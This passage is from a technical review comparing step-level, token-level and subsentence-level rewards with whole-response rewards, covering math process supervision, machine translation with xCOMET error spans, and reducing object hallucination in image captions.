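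The reward model, based on GPT-4, predicts the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score a solution. Lightman and colleagues used it for best-of-$n$ sampling and did not train the solver with reinforcement learning. The solutions it selected were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and it beat a reward model trained on final answers at every value of $n$. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its selections were correct for 72.9%, against 63.8% for the model trained on final answers.

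This comparison used human labels, but the training sets were very different. The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the annotators who labeled steps mostly saw convincing solutions with wrong answers. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used the large step-trained model instead of annotators to label data for smaller reward models. They varied the dataset from 1 to 200 solutions per problem and trained on identical solutions with either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels produced better reward models at every dataset size. This often-cited result therefore relies on labels from a model trained on human labels, not on human labels directly.

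Checking only final answers gives noisy outcome labels, because a solution can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Outcome labels from the large model, which can reject such solutions, worked better than final-answer checks but still worse than step labels. This noise therefore explains only part of the gap between outcome labels and step labels.

The rest is easier to understand in terms of information. If 90% of solutions to a hard problem contain an error, learning that a particular solution contains one provides about 0.15 bits. If the first error is equally likely to be at any of ten steps, its position provides another 3.3 bits. Both reward models were trained on the same number of solutions, but the step-trained one received much more information from each wrong solution. Where final answers can be checked for free, a comparison at equal annotation cost could have a different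 result. Lightman and colleagues argue that for tasks without such answers, judging a solution requires looking for its first mistake anyway, so marking the position takes little extra work.

### A theorem about outcome labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a result that seems to contradict this. They consider a process with $H$ steps in which each step has a true reward and the outcome label is the sum of these rewards. A learner sees $n$ sequences with only their sums, and picks the step-reward function $\hat r$ that fits the sums best from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates. If $J(\pi)$ is the true expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the learner's estimate, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

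$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The coverage measure $C(\pi)$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes any action in any state more often than the policy that produced the data. To reach a given error, the learner thus needs a number of sequences proportional to $H^3 C(\pi)$. The number needed to learn from step rewards also grows with coverage, so learning from outcome labels is harder by at most a factor polynomial in $H$.

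The result is surprising because errors at different steps can cancel, so the sum can be correct even when the step rewards are wrong. The proof uses the fact that many sequences pass through the same state. What happens after a state doesn't depend on how the process reached it, so if the total error before the state varied between sequences, the later errors couldn't cancel it in every case, and some sums would be wrong. The total error before the state must therefore be almost the same for every sequence that reaches it, and the later errors must offset that amount.

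A fixed transfer of credit at each state can remain, as in the altered rule for the dog and the tree. The theorem shows that a learner can estimate the total reward of a policy without solving the identification problem, and that estimate is enough to choose a good policy.

Three assumptions matter for language models: the true reward must be a sum of step rewards, the candidate reward functions must include it, and the data must cover what the new policy will do. A version of the theorem for Bradley-Terry preferences has an additional factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible total rewards. If totals can differ by 3, this factor includes $e^6$, or about 400.

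Coverage is the hardest condition to meet. In ordinary text generation, the state is the entire text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering states therefore means covering whole sequences. If a policy makes each of 100 tokens in some response 10% more likely than the data policy did, that response becomes $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times as likely. The bound is then practically useless, though it is more informative for robots, where many paths lead to the same position.

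The paper also proves that the change an action makes to the expected total, under any fixed policy, is a valid step reward and leads to the same best policy. Using the expected total itself as the step reward can lead to a worse policy, because it counts early success again at every later step. If partial scores are treated as predictions of the final score, this supports using the differences between them, as in Qiu and colleagues' formula and the suggested use of Nikulkov's model. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the raw partial scores instead, their policy did worse than one trained on a holistic model.

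### How both results can hold

The theorem describes how the amount of data must grow, but it allows large differences between the number of outcome labels and step labels needed at any particular size. With ten steps, $H^3$ is 1,000, so a learner that needed a thousand times as many outcome labels as step labels would still satisfy the theorem. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but Lightman and colleagues tested at most 200 solutions per problem, and even a much smaller factor would matter at that scale.

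Their experiment also falls outside the theorem's assumptions. A correct-or-incorrect label contains less information than an exact sum of step rewards, since a solution with nine right steps and one wrong one is labeled wrong. The outcome-trained network was also an ordinary classifier, whereas the learner in the theorem fits step rewards to their sum. Jia and colleagues suggest that gaps found in practice come from the learning algorithms, not from a fundamental lack of information in outcome labels.

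For hallucination, the coverage condition suggests that the most useful preference data would contain many pairs that are identical except for one claim. The difference in total score within such a pair has to come from that claim or from how the later text fits with it. The corrected responses in RLHF-V are close to this ideal. Although they formally give preferences between whole responses, a reward model trained on them would have far less freedom to attribute the difference to the tree.

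## Machine translation: sentence-level and token-level rewards compared

A reward model trained on whole-response preferences has to infer where the errors are. In machine translation, professional translators have been marking errors for years, and researchers have trained evaluators on those marks. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2026; first appeared November 2024) used one such evaluator, xCOMET, to compare three ways of training a translation model: PPO with one score per translation, PPO with a score for every token, and CPO, a variant of DPO. Token-level rewards did best on most automatic metrics. Human raters saw an advantage over sentence-level rewards in one of two tests.

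### How xCOMET scores a translation

xCOMET learned from annotations in the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, in which translators highlight each error and rate its severity. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, first trained the network on about a million translations with overall ratings, and then on 176,000 examples with marked errors, some of them synthetic. One of its two outputs is a score for the whole translation. The other labels each token as correct, minor, major or critical. A program joins neighbouring error tokens into a span and gives the span its most severe label.

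The spans also yield a score of their own. With $n$ counting the spans of each severity,

$$S = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 10\,n_{\text{critical}}}{25}\Big)$$

xCOMET's usual sentence score is a weighted average in which $S$ counts for two ninths. Ramos and colleagues tried both the usual score and $S$ as sentence-level rewards. The version with $S$ is the better control for token-level training, because both rewards then come from the same error spans.

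### One major error under each reward

The German word *Bank* can mean a bench or a bank. Suppose the policy translates "Der Mann sitzt auf einer Bank im Park" as "The man sits on a bank in the park", and xCOMET marks "bank" as a major error. Then $S$ is 0.80. If the policy had written "bench", $S$ would be 1.00.

Sentence-level PPO assigns the 0.80 reward to the last token. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes such a reward as equivalent to giving every token the same reward, which here includes "bank".

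For token-level training, a severity map turns each label into a reward. Ramos and colleagues tried five maps. The last two columns show the summed rewards for the example, counting each word as one token.

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | Total with "bank" | Total with "bench" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | −5 | 0 |
| Graded (the researchers' own) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 66 | 72 |
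| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 201 | 225 |
| Reversed graded | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | −12 | −9 |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 7 | 9 |

Every map gives "bank" a lower reward than the words around it, but the maps affect length very differently. The graded map, which the researchers used for their main results, favours longer translations because even a critical error gets a point. An extra word that xCOMET does not mark as an error gets 8, more than the 6 lost by writing "bank" for "bench". The MQM map favours shorter translations because leaving out a clause loses no points, as xCOMET labels only words that are in the translation.

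### Models and training

Most experiments used NLLB-200, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters that covers about 200 languages. The researchers fine-tuned it on human translations, using 242,000 English–French examples and 42.3 million English–German ones, and then trained it with PPO. They also trained Gemma 2, a general-purpose language model with 2 billion parameters, and tested it on translation between English and each of German, Russian and Chinese.

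CPO comes from *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024). As *InPars+* (2025) explains, it replaces DPO's reference model with a uniform distribution. That distribution gives both translations the same probability, so it cancels and the preference term becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\big]$$

CPO also trains the policy to imitate the preferred translation. Here each pair consisted of a human translation and one by the model, and the preferred translation was the one with the higher xCOMET score.

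### Automatic metrics

The table shows the results for English to German. BLEU measures word overlap with a human translation, and chrF measures character overlap. The other four metrics are neural networks, and all but CometKiwi use a human translation for comparison. The sentence-level row uses $S$ as the reward.

| Training | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | xCOMET | CometKiwi | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
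| NLLB, before training | 41.60 | 66.34 | 86.94 | 94.69 | 72.46 | 76.42 |
| Supervised | 43.07 | 67.38 | 87.18 | 94.97 | 72.57 | 76.35 |
| Supervised, then sentence-level PPO | 43.03 | 67.29 | 87.10 | 95.50 | 72.40 | 76.72 |
| Supervised, then token-level PPO | 42.63 | 67.47 | 88.27 | 96.18 | 75.16 | 77.60 |
| Supervised, then CPO | 42.30 | 66.10 | 87.02 | 95.31 | 73.08 | 76.70 |

The next table gives the difference between token-level and sentence-level PPO for every test. For Gemma, the sentence-level reward is xCOMET's usual score.

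| Test | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | xCOMET | CometKiwi | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −0.40 | +0.18 | +1.17 | +0.68 | +2.76 | +0.88 |
| German to English | +0.16 | −0.20 | +0.70 | +0.85 | +0.31 | +0.90 |
| English to French | +0.82 | −7.53 | +1.09 | +0.49 | +1.03 | +1.18 |
| French to English | +0.45 | −6.49 | +0.15 | −0.26 | +1.18 | +0.36 |
| Gemma, from English | +0.28 | +1.00 | +0.92 | +1.04 | +1.47 | +1.18 |
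| Gemma, into English | +0.15 | 0.00 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.38 | +0.26 |

The gains on neural metrics are consistent, and fairly large for English to German and English to French. BLEU rises or falls by less than a point, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between repeated training runs. From French to English, the token-level policy scored lower on xCOMET, the evaluator that supplied its reward, than the policy after supervised training alone (95.27 against 95.34). This contradicts the paper's statement that token-level training scored best on all neural metrics in every direction.

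Ramos and colleagues suggest that chrF for French dropped by about seven points because token-level training may neglect character-level accuracy. A difference in how they computed chrF for these runs seems a more likely cause. With the MQM map, the English-to-French policy matched the supervised one to within 0.1 on the other five metrics but scored seven points lower on chrF. BLEU and chrF both measure overlap with the same human translations, so a real loss of that size should have shown up in BLEU as well.

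### Only one map helped

The gain also depends on the severity map. In English-to-French translation, the graded map scored 87.17 on COMET-22. The MQM, reversed graded and binary maps all scored between 85.8 and 86.0, no better than supervised training (86.01) or sentence-level PPO (86.08). The reversed MQM map scored only 82.20.

Ramos and colleagues conclude that gradual steps between severities make learning more stable. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reversed graded map also has gradual steps. It differs from the graded map in giving every token a negative reward instead of a positive one. A useful control would have subtracted 8 from every reward in the graded map, giving 0, −4, −6 and −7. This keeps the differences between labels but removes the bonus for length. Severe padding would have lowered BLEU, so the bonus evidently didn't lead to much padding, but it may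 still have discouraged omissions.

The gain from token-level rewards also depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. They raised COMET-22 by 1.14 points over sentence-level rewards with PPO, but by only 0.13 with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm.

Another pair of runs comes closer to isolating the effect of credit assignment. One used BLEU as a sentence-level reward. The other turned it into a token-level reward based on partial translations, using reward shaping, which in its standard form leaves the best policy unchanged. In all four NLLB tests, the token-level version's final BLEU score was slightly lower, by 0.06 to 0.41 points. BLEU is a poor measure of unfinished sentences, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from assigning rewards to the right tokens, but moving a reward to earlier tokens was clearly not enough by itself to improve BLEU.

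### CPO

In all four NLLB tests, CPO scored higher than supervised training on xCOMET but 0.2 to 1.7 points lower on BLEU. Sentence-level PPO is the fairest comparison for CPO because it also uses one judgement per translation. PPO beat CPO on BLEU in every test, by 0.15 to 1.80 points. The two were often close on the neural metrics, and CPO was ahead on xCOMET, CometKiwi and BLEURT when translating from German to English.

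PPO was also on-policy and CPO off-policy, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment does not test fine-grained direct optimisation. The natural comparison for token-level PPO would be the method Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues used in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2025), where they fine-tuned translation models directly on human-marked error spans without a reward model.

### Human ratings

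Two professional translators rated 200 English-to-German translations from 0 to 100.

| Translation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Supervised | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentence-level PPO | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Token-level PPO | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Both raters preferred PPO to supervised training and CPO, but neither rated token-level PPO meaningfully higher than sentence-level PPO. Averaged over the raters, sentence-level PPO scored 0.7 points higher, even though token-level PPO scored more than a point higher on COMET-22.

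The second test favoured token-level training. The researchers applied both rewards to Tower, a language model specialised in translation, and sampled English-to-German texts evenly across several ranges of length. The token-level policy averaged 82.6 points, 2.3 more than the sentence-level policy. It led in every length range, by more on longer texts. If the difference between the two ratings of a text has a standard deviation of 15 points, the average difference over 200 texts has a standard error of about 1.1, so the overall lead is fairly good but not conclusive evidence.

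Token-level rewards should help most on longer texts, where a single score has to cover more tokens. PPO's discount setting may also have contributed. In the NLLB experiments, PPO discounted later rewards by 1% per token, so a reward at the end of a 100-token text counts for only 37% of its value at the first token. A token's own reward isn't discounted. If the Tower runs used the same discount, sentence-level training was at an extra disadvantage on long texts.

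Ramos and colleagues also report that the average reward rose more steadily during token-level training. They note that the scales of the two curves aren't comparable, and a steady rise shows only that the policy is getting better at earning its reward.

### When the reward and the metrics are related

The main weakness of the automatic evaluation is that xCOMET supplied the rewards and much of the evaluation used closely related metrics. xCOMET has the same architecture as a scaled-up CometKiwi, and CometKiwi shows the largest gain in the comparison, 2.76 points. Neural translation metrics are also often trained on similar human ratings, so they can share mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake in xCOMET would score higher on the other metrics too, even if its translations were no better.

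Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, measured this effect, which they call metric interference. They had a model write 20 Chinese translations of each English text and used COMET-22 to choose among them. Compared with ordinary decoding, this raised COMET-22 from 87.22 to 88.38, xCOMET from 87.27 to 87.95 and CometKiwi from 81.23 to 81.95, but lowered BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21. In a separate comparison with human scores, the metric used for selection again overestimated the improvement.

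Pombal and colleagues' evidence comes from selecting translations and filtering training data, not from reinforcement learning. Filtering had milder effects than selection and usually also improved BLEU. BLEU didn't collapse under token-level PPO either, so interference on the scale seen with selection is unlikely there. But Pombal and colleagues cite an estimate that people would prefer the better system more than 90% of the time when it leads by over one COMET point. They warn that interference makes this figure too optimistic, and the first human test is consistent with that warning.

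Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used chrF++, a variant of chrF, as their main metric for this reason. They trained NLLB-200 with GRPO on sentence-level scores, half of them from CometKiwi, and chrF++ improved for all 13 languages tested. The largest gain was 5.03 points for Traditional Chinese, where NLLB was weakest before training. Arabic, where it was already strong, gained only 0.10. Sentence-level rewards can therefore work well where there is room to improve. Ramos and colleagues' sentence-level runs may have had little room to improve in German and French.

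### How well xCOMET locates errors

Token-level training also depends on xCOMET marking the right words. For English to German, its larger version reached an F1 score of only 0.32 against human error spans, although GPT-4 did worse, at 0.26. *In the Blind* (2026) tested xCOMET on 542 translated documents with at least one human-marked error. xCOMET found 45.8% of the human spans, but only 19.8% of the spans it flagged overlapped a human one. The translations were among those people had rated best, so they contained few errors.

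In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025), removing low-confidence error flags made the spans more accurate but worsened xCOMET's ranking of whole translations. The removed flags evidently carry some information about overall quality even when they mark the wrong words. When such flags are used as token rewards, they penalise correct words, and PPO has to average out these mistakes over many translations.

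### Later token-level rewards

*MT-RewardTree* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on pairs of translations that share a beginning and differ from the next token onward. A model completed the translation three times for each of the two most likely next tokens, and the token with the higher average CometKiwi score was labelled better. The reward model picked the better token 66.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% after training on ordinary pairs. The shared beginning narrows down where the difference in quality arose, but the labels still depend on CometKiwi's scores. The paper used the reward model to guide and select translations, not to train a policy.

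*PAMT* (2026) adds rewards for intermediate steps to GRPO. A step's reward is how much it makes the human translation more predictable to the reference model, and the algorithm divides that reward evenly among the step's tokens.

The largest application is TranslateGemma, a family of translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) cites Ramos and colleagues as the inspiration for its token-level rewards. During reinforcement learning, one evaluator marks translation errors and another marks phrases that a native speaker wouldn't write. The algorithm adds the resulting token-level advantages to those from whole-translation scores, so a translation can be rewarded for its overall quality while individual words in it are penalized.

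Google compared the finished models with Gemma 3, the general-purpose models it had started from, so the results don't separate the effect of the token-level rewards from that of supervised training. When professional translators marked errors in ten language pairs, the 27-billion-parameter version beat Gemma 3 in seven. It was level in the two pairs with German as the target language, and worse from Japanese to English because it mistranslated more names. On a separate test set, however, its English-to-German score on MetricX, a neural metric that also served as a reward, was clearly better than Gemma 3's, at 1.19 compared with 1.63 (lower is better).

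## Subsentence rewards and the problem of saying less in image description

A vision-language model can hallucinate less simply by mentioning fewer things, because a description of a photograph, unlike a translation, has no fixed content that it must include. Several of the methods above lowered coverage along with hallucination. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, found that GRPO strongly pushes a policy towards mentioning less. Their alternative, SCAPO (subsentence-level credit assignment for on-policy optimisation), rewards or penalises each part of a sentence separately. It made descriptions much more complete, but lowered the share of invented objects only slightly.

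### Fewer claims, fewer errors

Models can also say less without further training. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods that change how a trained model generates text. Across these methods, descriptions with fewer invented objects tended to mention fewer real ones. The correlation between the hallucination rate and coverage, the share of real objects mentioned, was 0.73 on COCO and 0.70 on AMBER. On COCO, two of the six methods reduced hallucination without losing real objects, though members of the paper's team had developed both. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that most methods it compared lowered coverage on AMBER, while its own method kept coverage slightly above the original model's 51.0%.

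Reinforcement learning can push this trade-off further. Suppose GRPO's reward is minus the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. For the photograph of the man on the bench, one response mentions the man, the bench, the tree and an invented dog, and scores −0.25. Another consists only of "A man sits on a bench" and scores 0. If the group averages −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the advantages are −1 and +1.5. Every token about the tree becomes less likely, and the next batch contains more short descriptions. More training would not restore mentions of the tree, because this reward gives nothing for them.

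### DOPA: labels for what is there and what is not

Rewarding true claims requires labels for the objects a policy mentions. COCO's standard labels cover 80 kinds of object, which do not include trees, so a policy trained on them gets no credit for correctly mentioning one. Long and colleagues therefore built DOPA (dense object presence and absence), which marks each of 160 object labels as present or absent in each of 5,000 COCO training images, for a total of 800,000 judgements.

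The researchers took the labels from objects that the policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, often mentioned in its descriptions, and linked 894 words and phrases to them. A larger vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged every image-label pair. For labels that caused confusion, such as "chair" and "bench", the researchers wrote detailed instructions and ran the judge again. People checked 30 random pairs for each label, and the researchers repeated the process until a new sample contained no errors.

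This check is weaker than it sounds. A label with a 5% error rate would pass any one round about 21% of the time. In addition, 76 of the 160 labels apply to fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images. If the samples were drawn evenly from all images, 30 pairs for such a label would include, on average, fewer than one image containing the object, so the check would do little to test whether the judge finds rare objects.

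Once the labels exist, scoring a description takes only a lookup. DOPA covers an average of 5.1 objects per description from the original policy, compared with 2.7 for COCO's labels.

### Scoring each subsentence

SCAPO divides a response into subsentences and counts three things in each one: listed objects that are present and new to the response ($n^{\text{new}}$), present objects that the response has already mentioned ($n^{\text{rep}}$), and absent objects ($n^{\text{hal}}$). The reward for subsentence $j$ is

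$$r_j = \begin{cases} -r_h\,\lambda(n_j^{\text{hal}}) & \text{if it mentions an absent object} \\ -r_{\text{reg}} & \text{if it mentions no listed object} \\ r_g\,\lambda(n_j^{\text{new}}) + r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda(n_j^{\text{rep}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the experiments, $r_h = r_g = 1$, $r_{\text{reg}} = 0.1$, $r_{\text{rep}} = 0$ and $\lambda(n) = \min(n, 1)$. A subsentence therefore gets −1 for any number of false objects, even if it also names real ones, and +1 for any number of new real ones. The small penalty $r_{\text{reg}}$ discourages general remarks.

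The table applies these values to a short description of the bench photograph, assuming that the vocabulary includes "man", "bench", "dog" and "tree" but no other word in the text.

| Subsentence | Listed objects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A man sits on a bench, | man and bench (new) | +1 |
| with a dog at his feet. | dog (absent) | −1 |
| Behind him stands a tree, | tree (new) | +1 |
| and the mood is peaceful. | none | −0.1 |
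| The man looks relaxed. | man (repeated) | 0 |

SCAPO uses each reward directly as the advantage of every token in that subsentence. The words about the tree become more likely and the words about the dog less likely, regardless of the rest of the response. The method needs no value model or comparison with other responses. Training still includes a penalty for policy drift.

The labels cover only whether objects are present. If the man is standing beside the bench, the first subsentence still gets a reward of +1, and so would "a blue tree". A true statement about an object outside the vocabulary lowers the reward by 0.1.

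### Results on COCO and AMBER

The main measure, the Caption Score, is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of mentioned objects that are really present (one minus the hallucination rate). With COCO's labels, the original Qwen2.5-VL has a hallucination rate of 15.1% and coverage of 64.3%, so its score is

$$\frac{2 \times 84.9 \times 64.3}{84.9 + 64.3} = 73.2$$

The table compares SCAPO with DPO, GRPO and two later variants of GRPO. The last column shows scores on COCO images with the 160 DOPA labels, which the researchers added to the test images separately.

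| Training | AMBER | COCO | COCO images, DOPA labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 47.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

All three methods with one advantage per response scored below the untrained model. A separate test, in which an AI judge broke responses into small factual statements, shows why. When asked for detail, the untrained model made 41.6 statements per response, compared with 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after DAPO, though a larger share of the statements was true after either method. SCAPO kept the number of statements about the same as the untrained model's and also made them more accurate.

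SCAPO produced smaller gains on a second model, Qwen3-VL, whose Caption Score rose from 72.8 to 76.2 on COCO and from 76.0 to 78.8 on AMBER.

Long and colleagues also report that SCAPO answers 87.4% of AMBER's yes/no questions correctly, compared with 83.9% for the original model. Most of this gain came from having the model describe the image before answering, which raised the original model's score to 86.9% without additional training.

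### More true objects, about as many false ones

The Caption Score does not show how little the hallucination rate changed. SCAPO lowered that rate from 15.1% to 13.4% on COCO and from 4.9% to 4.8% on AMBER. Coverage rose from 64.3% to 73.7% on COCO and from 64.0% to 73.2% on AMBER.

These rates also give the number of false objects. For every 100 objects in the COCO images, the original model mentions 64.3 and invents $64.3 \times 0.151/0.849 \approx 11.4$. After SCAPO, the policy mentions 73.7 and invents $73.7 \times 0.134/0.866 \approx 11.4$. On AMBER, the number of invented objects rises slightly, from 3.3 to 3.7. By these measures, SCAPO trained the policy to mention more true objects without adding many false ones, but did not reduce the number of false ones. MMHal-Bench better supports the paper's conclusion that SCAPO substantially reduces unsupported content. The hallucination rate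 there fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, or from 38 responses to 32.

The reward itself may explain this pattern. If a subsentence names one new object that is present with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. A general remark receives −0.1, so naming the object has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ exceeds 45%. A policy that maximizes this reward should therefore mention many objects whose presence is uncertain. With $r_h = 3$, the threshold would rise to about 73%, which would probably lower both hallucination and coverage. The ablations do not vary this coefficient.

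They do vary other parts of the reward and measure the effect on MMHal-Bench. Letting true objects offset false ones in the same subsentence left the hallucination rate at 33.3%. Dropping the penalty for general remarks gave 34.4%, and giving repeated objects the full reward gave 37.5%. On 96 questions, the rates differ by zero, one and four responses, too few to show which parts matter.

The labels had a larger effect. When the researchers ran SCAPO with COCO's labels instead of DOPA's, the coverage and hallucination rates on AMBER corresponded to a Caption Score of 78.1, compared with 76.5 originally and 82.8 with DOPA. DOPA's denser labels therefore account for about three quarters of the gain on AMBER. On COCO, however, training on COCO's own labels gives 82.3, better than the 79.6 with DOPA. The policy evidently learns to mention the kinds of object that its reward covers.

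### What the comparison holds fixed

GRPO and SCAPO are both on-policy and started from the same policy. They used the same DOPA images and labels, with eight responses per prompt, so the labels do not explain SCAPO's advantage over GRPO.

However, it does not isolate credit granularity, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group while SCAPO uses them as they are. Most subsentences with a listed object are correct, so most of SCAPO's nonzero advantages are positive at the start of training. Subtracting a suitable baseline would leave the expected update unchanged but could make it less noisy.

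The paper also doesn't specify how the main GRPO run turned the labels into one reward per response, and this choice matters a great deal. Even averaging SCAPO's own rewards would favour short descriptions. The five subsentences in the example average 0.18, while "A man sits on a bench" alone scores 1. Summing the rewards instead would give 0.9 and 1, and the longer description would score much higher than the short one if it didn't mention the dog. A GRPO run with this sum would be the natural control.

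The gap between SCAPO and DPO has even more possible causes. DPO learned from pairs of the original policy's responses, which Qwen3.6-27B judged separately, instead of from DOPA. It was also off-policy and compared whole responses. DPO scored slightly higher than the original model, so whole-response training doesn't always reduce the Caption Score, but the comparison doesn't show how DPO would do with DOPA's labels.

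SCAPO also differs from most part-level methods in having no learned reward model. The policy therefore cannot exploit such a model's mistakes, although it can exploit gaps in the vocabulary and errors in the labels. The results show how well subsentence credit works with nearly complete labels for the training images. A reward model judging new images would make more mistakes.

### Whole-response rewards for coverage

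Long and colleagues attribute models' tendency to say less to sparse labels and to giving the whole response one advantage. Their training curves show that the choice of reward matters too. When they trained with one reward per response that only penalised hallucination, the hallucination rate fell to 4%, but coverage also fell sharply. Using the Caption Score as the single reward instead increased coverage, but the hallucination rate rose to 17%.

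The second result follows partly from the formula. If $P$ is the share of mentioned objects that are present and $C$ is coverage, a small increase in $C$ raises their harmonic mean $(P/C)^2$ times as much as an equal increase in $P$. With DOPA's labels, the original policy has $P = 88.2\%$ and $C = 50.5\%$, so a small gain in coverage raises the mean about three times as much as an equal gain in accuracy. A policy can raise this reward by guessing at more objects.

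A similar reward worked better for a weaker model. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained InstructBLIP with PPO on a whole-response score that balances the accuracy and coverage of the objects mentioned. They report up to 41% less hallucination on COCO with coverage preserved. InstructBLIP mentioned more false objects than Qwen2.5-VL to begin with, which may explain the difference.

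*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) directly compares whole-response rewards. Its policy is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model first trained to imitate captions by Gemini 3 Pro. During GRPO training, Gemini lists the differences between each new caption and a reference caption of the same image. It checks each difference against the image, since the reference can also be wrong, and rates errors in either caption as minor, medium or severe. False claims usually count as severe and omissions as medium.

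A formula then combines these errors into one number. If the judge finds $D$ differences, and $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the weighted errors in the new caption and the reference, the *relative* reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{w_{\max} D}$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the weight of a severe error. The default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. Suppose there are five differences, the new caption contains one severe error, and the reference contains two medium ones. The reward is $0.5 - 0.5 \times (1.6 - 2.5)/8 \approx 0.56$, slightly better than a tie. An *actor-only* version ignores the reference's errors and gives $1 - 1.6/8 = 0.8$.

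All these runs assign credit as coarsely as an ordinary holistic reward does. The baselines used a single score from 0 to 10 from Gemini, with the same starting policy, images and training settings. The baseline policies soon hallucinated less, but their captions became much shorter and left out more facts. The relative reward kept captions long and omissions low. The table shows average F1 scores on CAPability, a separate benchmark for detailed captions, and on its counting category.

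| Reward | All categories | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Single score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Single score, without reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Listed differences, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 |
| Listed differences, actor-only | 69.3 | 45.6 |

A policy trained with one advantage per response can thus avoid saying less if the reward counts omissions explicitly. Gemini's single-score prompt included an instruction to penalise hallucination more than omission but didn't specify by how much, which may have encouraged cautious captions. When errors are listed, the developer can set the balance between the two by choosing the weights. On 160 test images, equal weights gave 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts per caption. The default weights gave 1.60 and 0.76, and heavier weights for serious errors gave 1.32 and 0.92.

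Gemini also counted these errors, so the policy may have learned to score well on Gemini's evaluations in particular. Human experts agreed with 87% of the roughly 300 Gemini labels they checked. GPT-5.2's counts correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for hallucinations but only 0.33 for missing facts, so the evidence on omissions is less reliable.

### SD-GRPO: the same scores, pooled or separate

*ClaimDiff-RL* keeps the credit coarse and changes how the score is calculated. *SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse in two experiments, which calculate the same segment scores but either average them into one reward or keep them separate. The experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Jing and Du lacked this control.

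SD-GRPO (segment-decomposed GRPO) applies GRPO's normalisation to each segment. If $r_{i,s}$ is the score of segment $s$ in response $i$, every token in that segment gets the advantage

$$A_{i,s} = \frac{r_{i,s} - \text{mean}_i(r_{i,s})}{\text{std}_i(r_{i,s})}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover segment $s$ in all responses to the prompt. This requires segments that correspond across responses. In the first experiment, the image consists of three, five or seven unrelated photographs side by side, and the policy describes them in order. Segment 3 is always the description of the third photograph. In an ordinary image description, the third subsentence might concern a tree in one response and a dog in another, so comparing their scores would make little sense. SCAPO avoids this by using fixed rewards.

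Separate scores should help more as the number of photographs grows. If $S$ segment scores are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between a segment's own advantage and the pooled one is $1/\sqrt{S}$. With seven photographs, a seventh of the variance in the pooled advantage comes from the photograph that a token describes, and the rest is noise from the other six.

The table shows BERTScore, which measures how similar a description is in meaning to one written by a person. The scores are averages over three training runs for two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

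| Photographs | 2B, pooled | 2B, separate | 4B, pooled | 4B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.370 | 0.383 | 0.365 | 0.380 |
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.341 | 0.353 |
| 7 | 0.332 | 0.357 | 0.323 | 0.351 |

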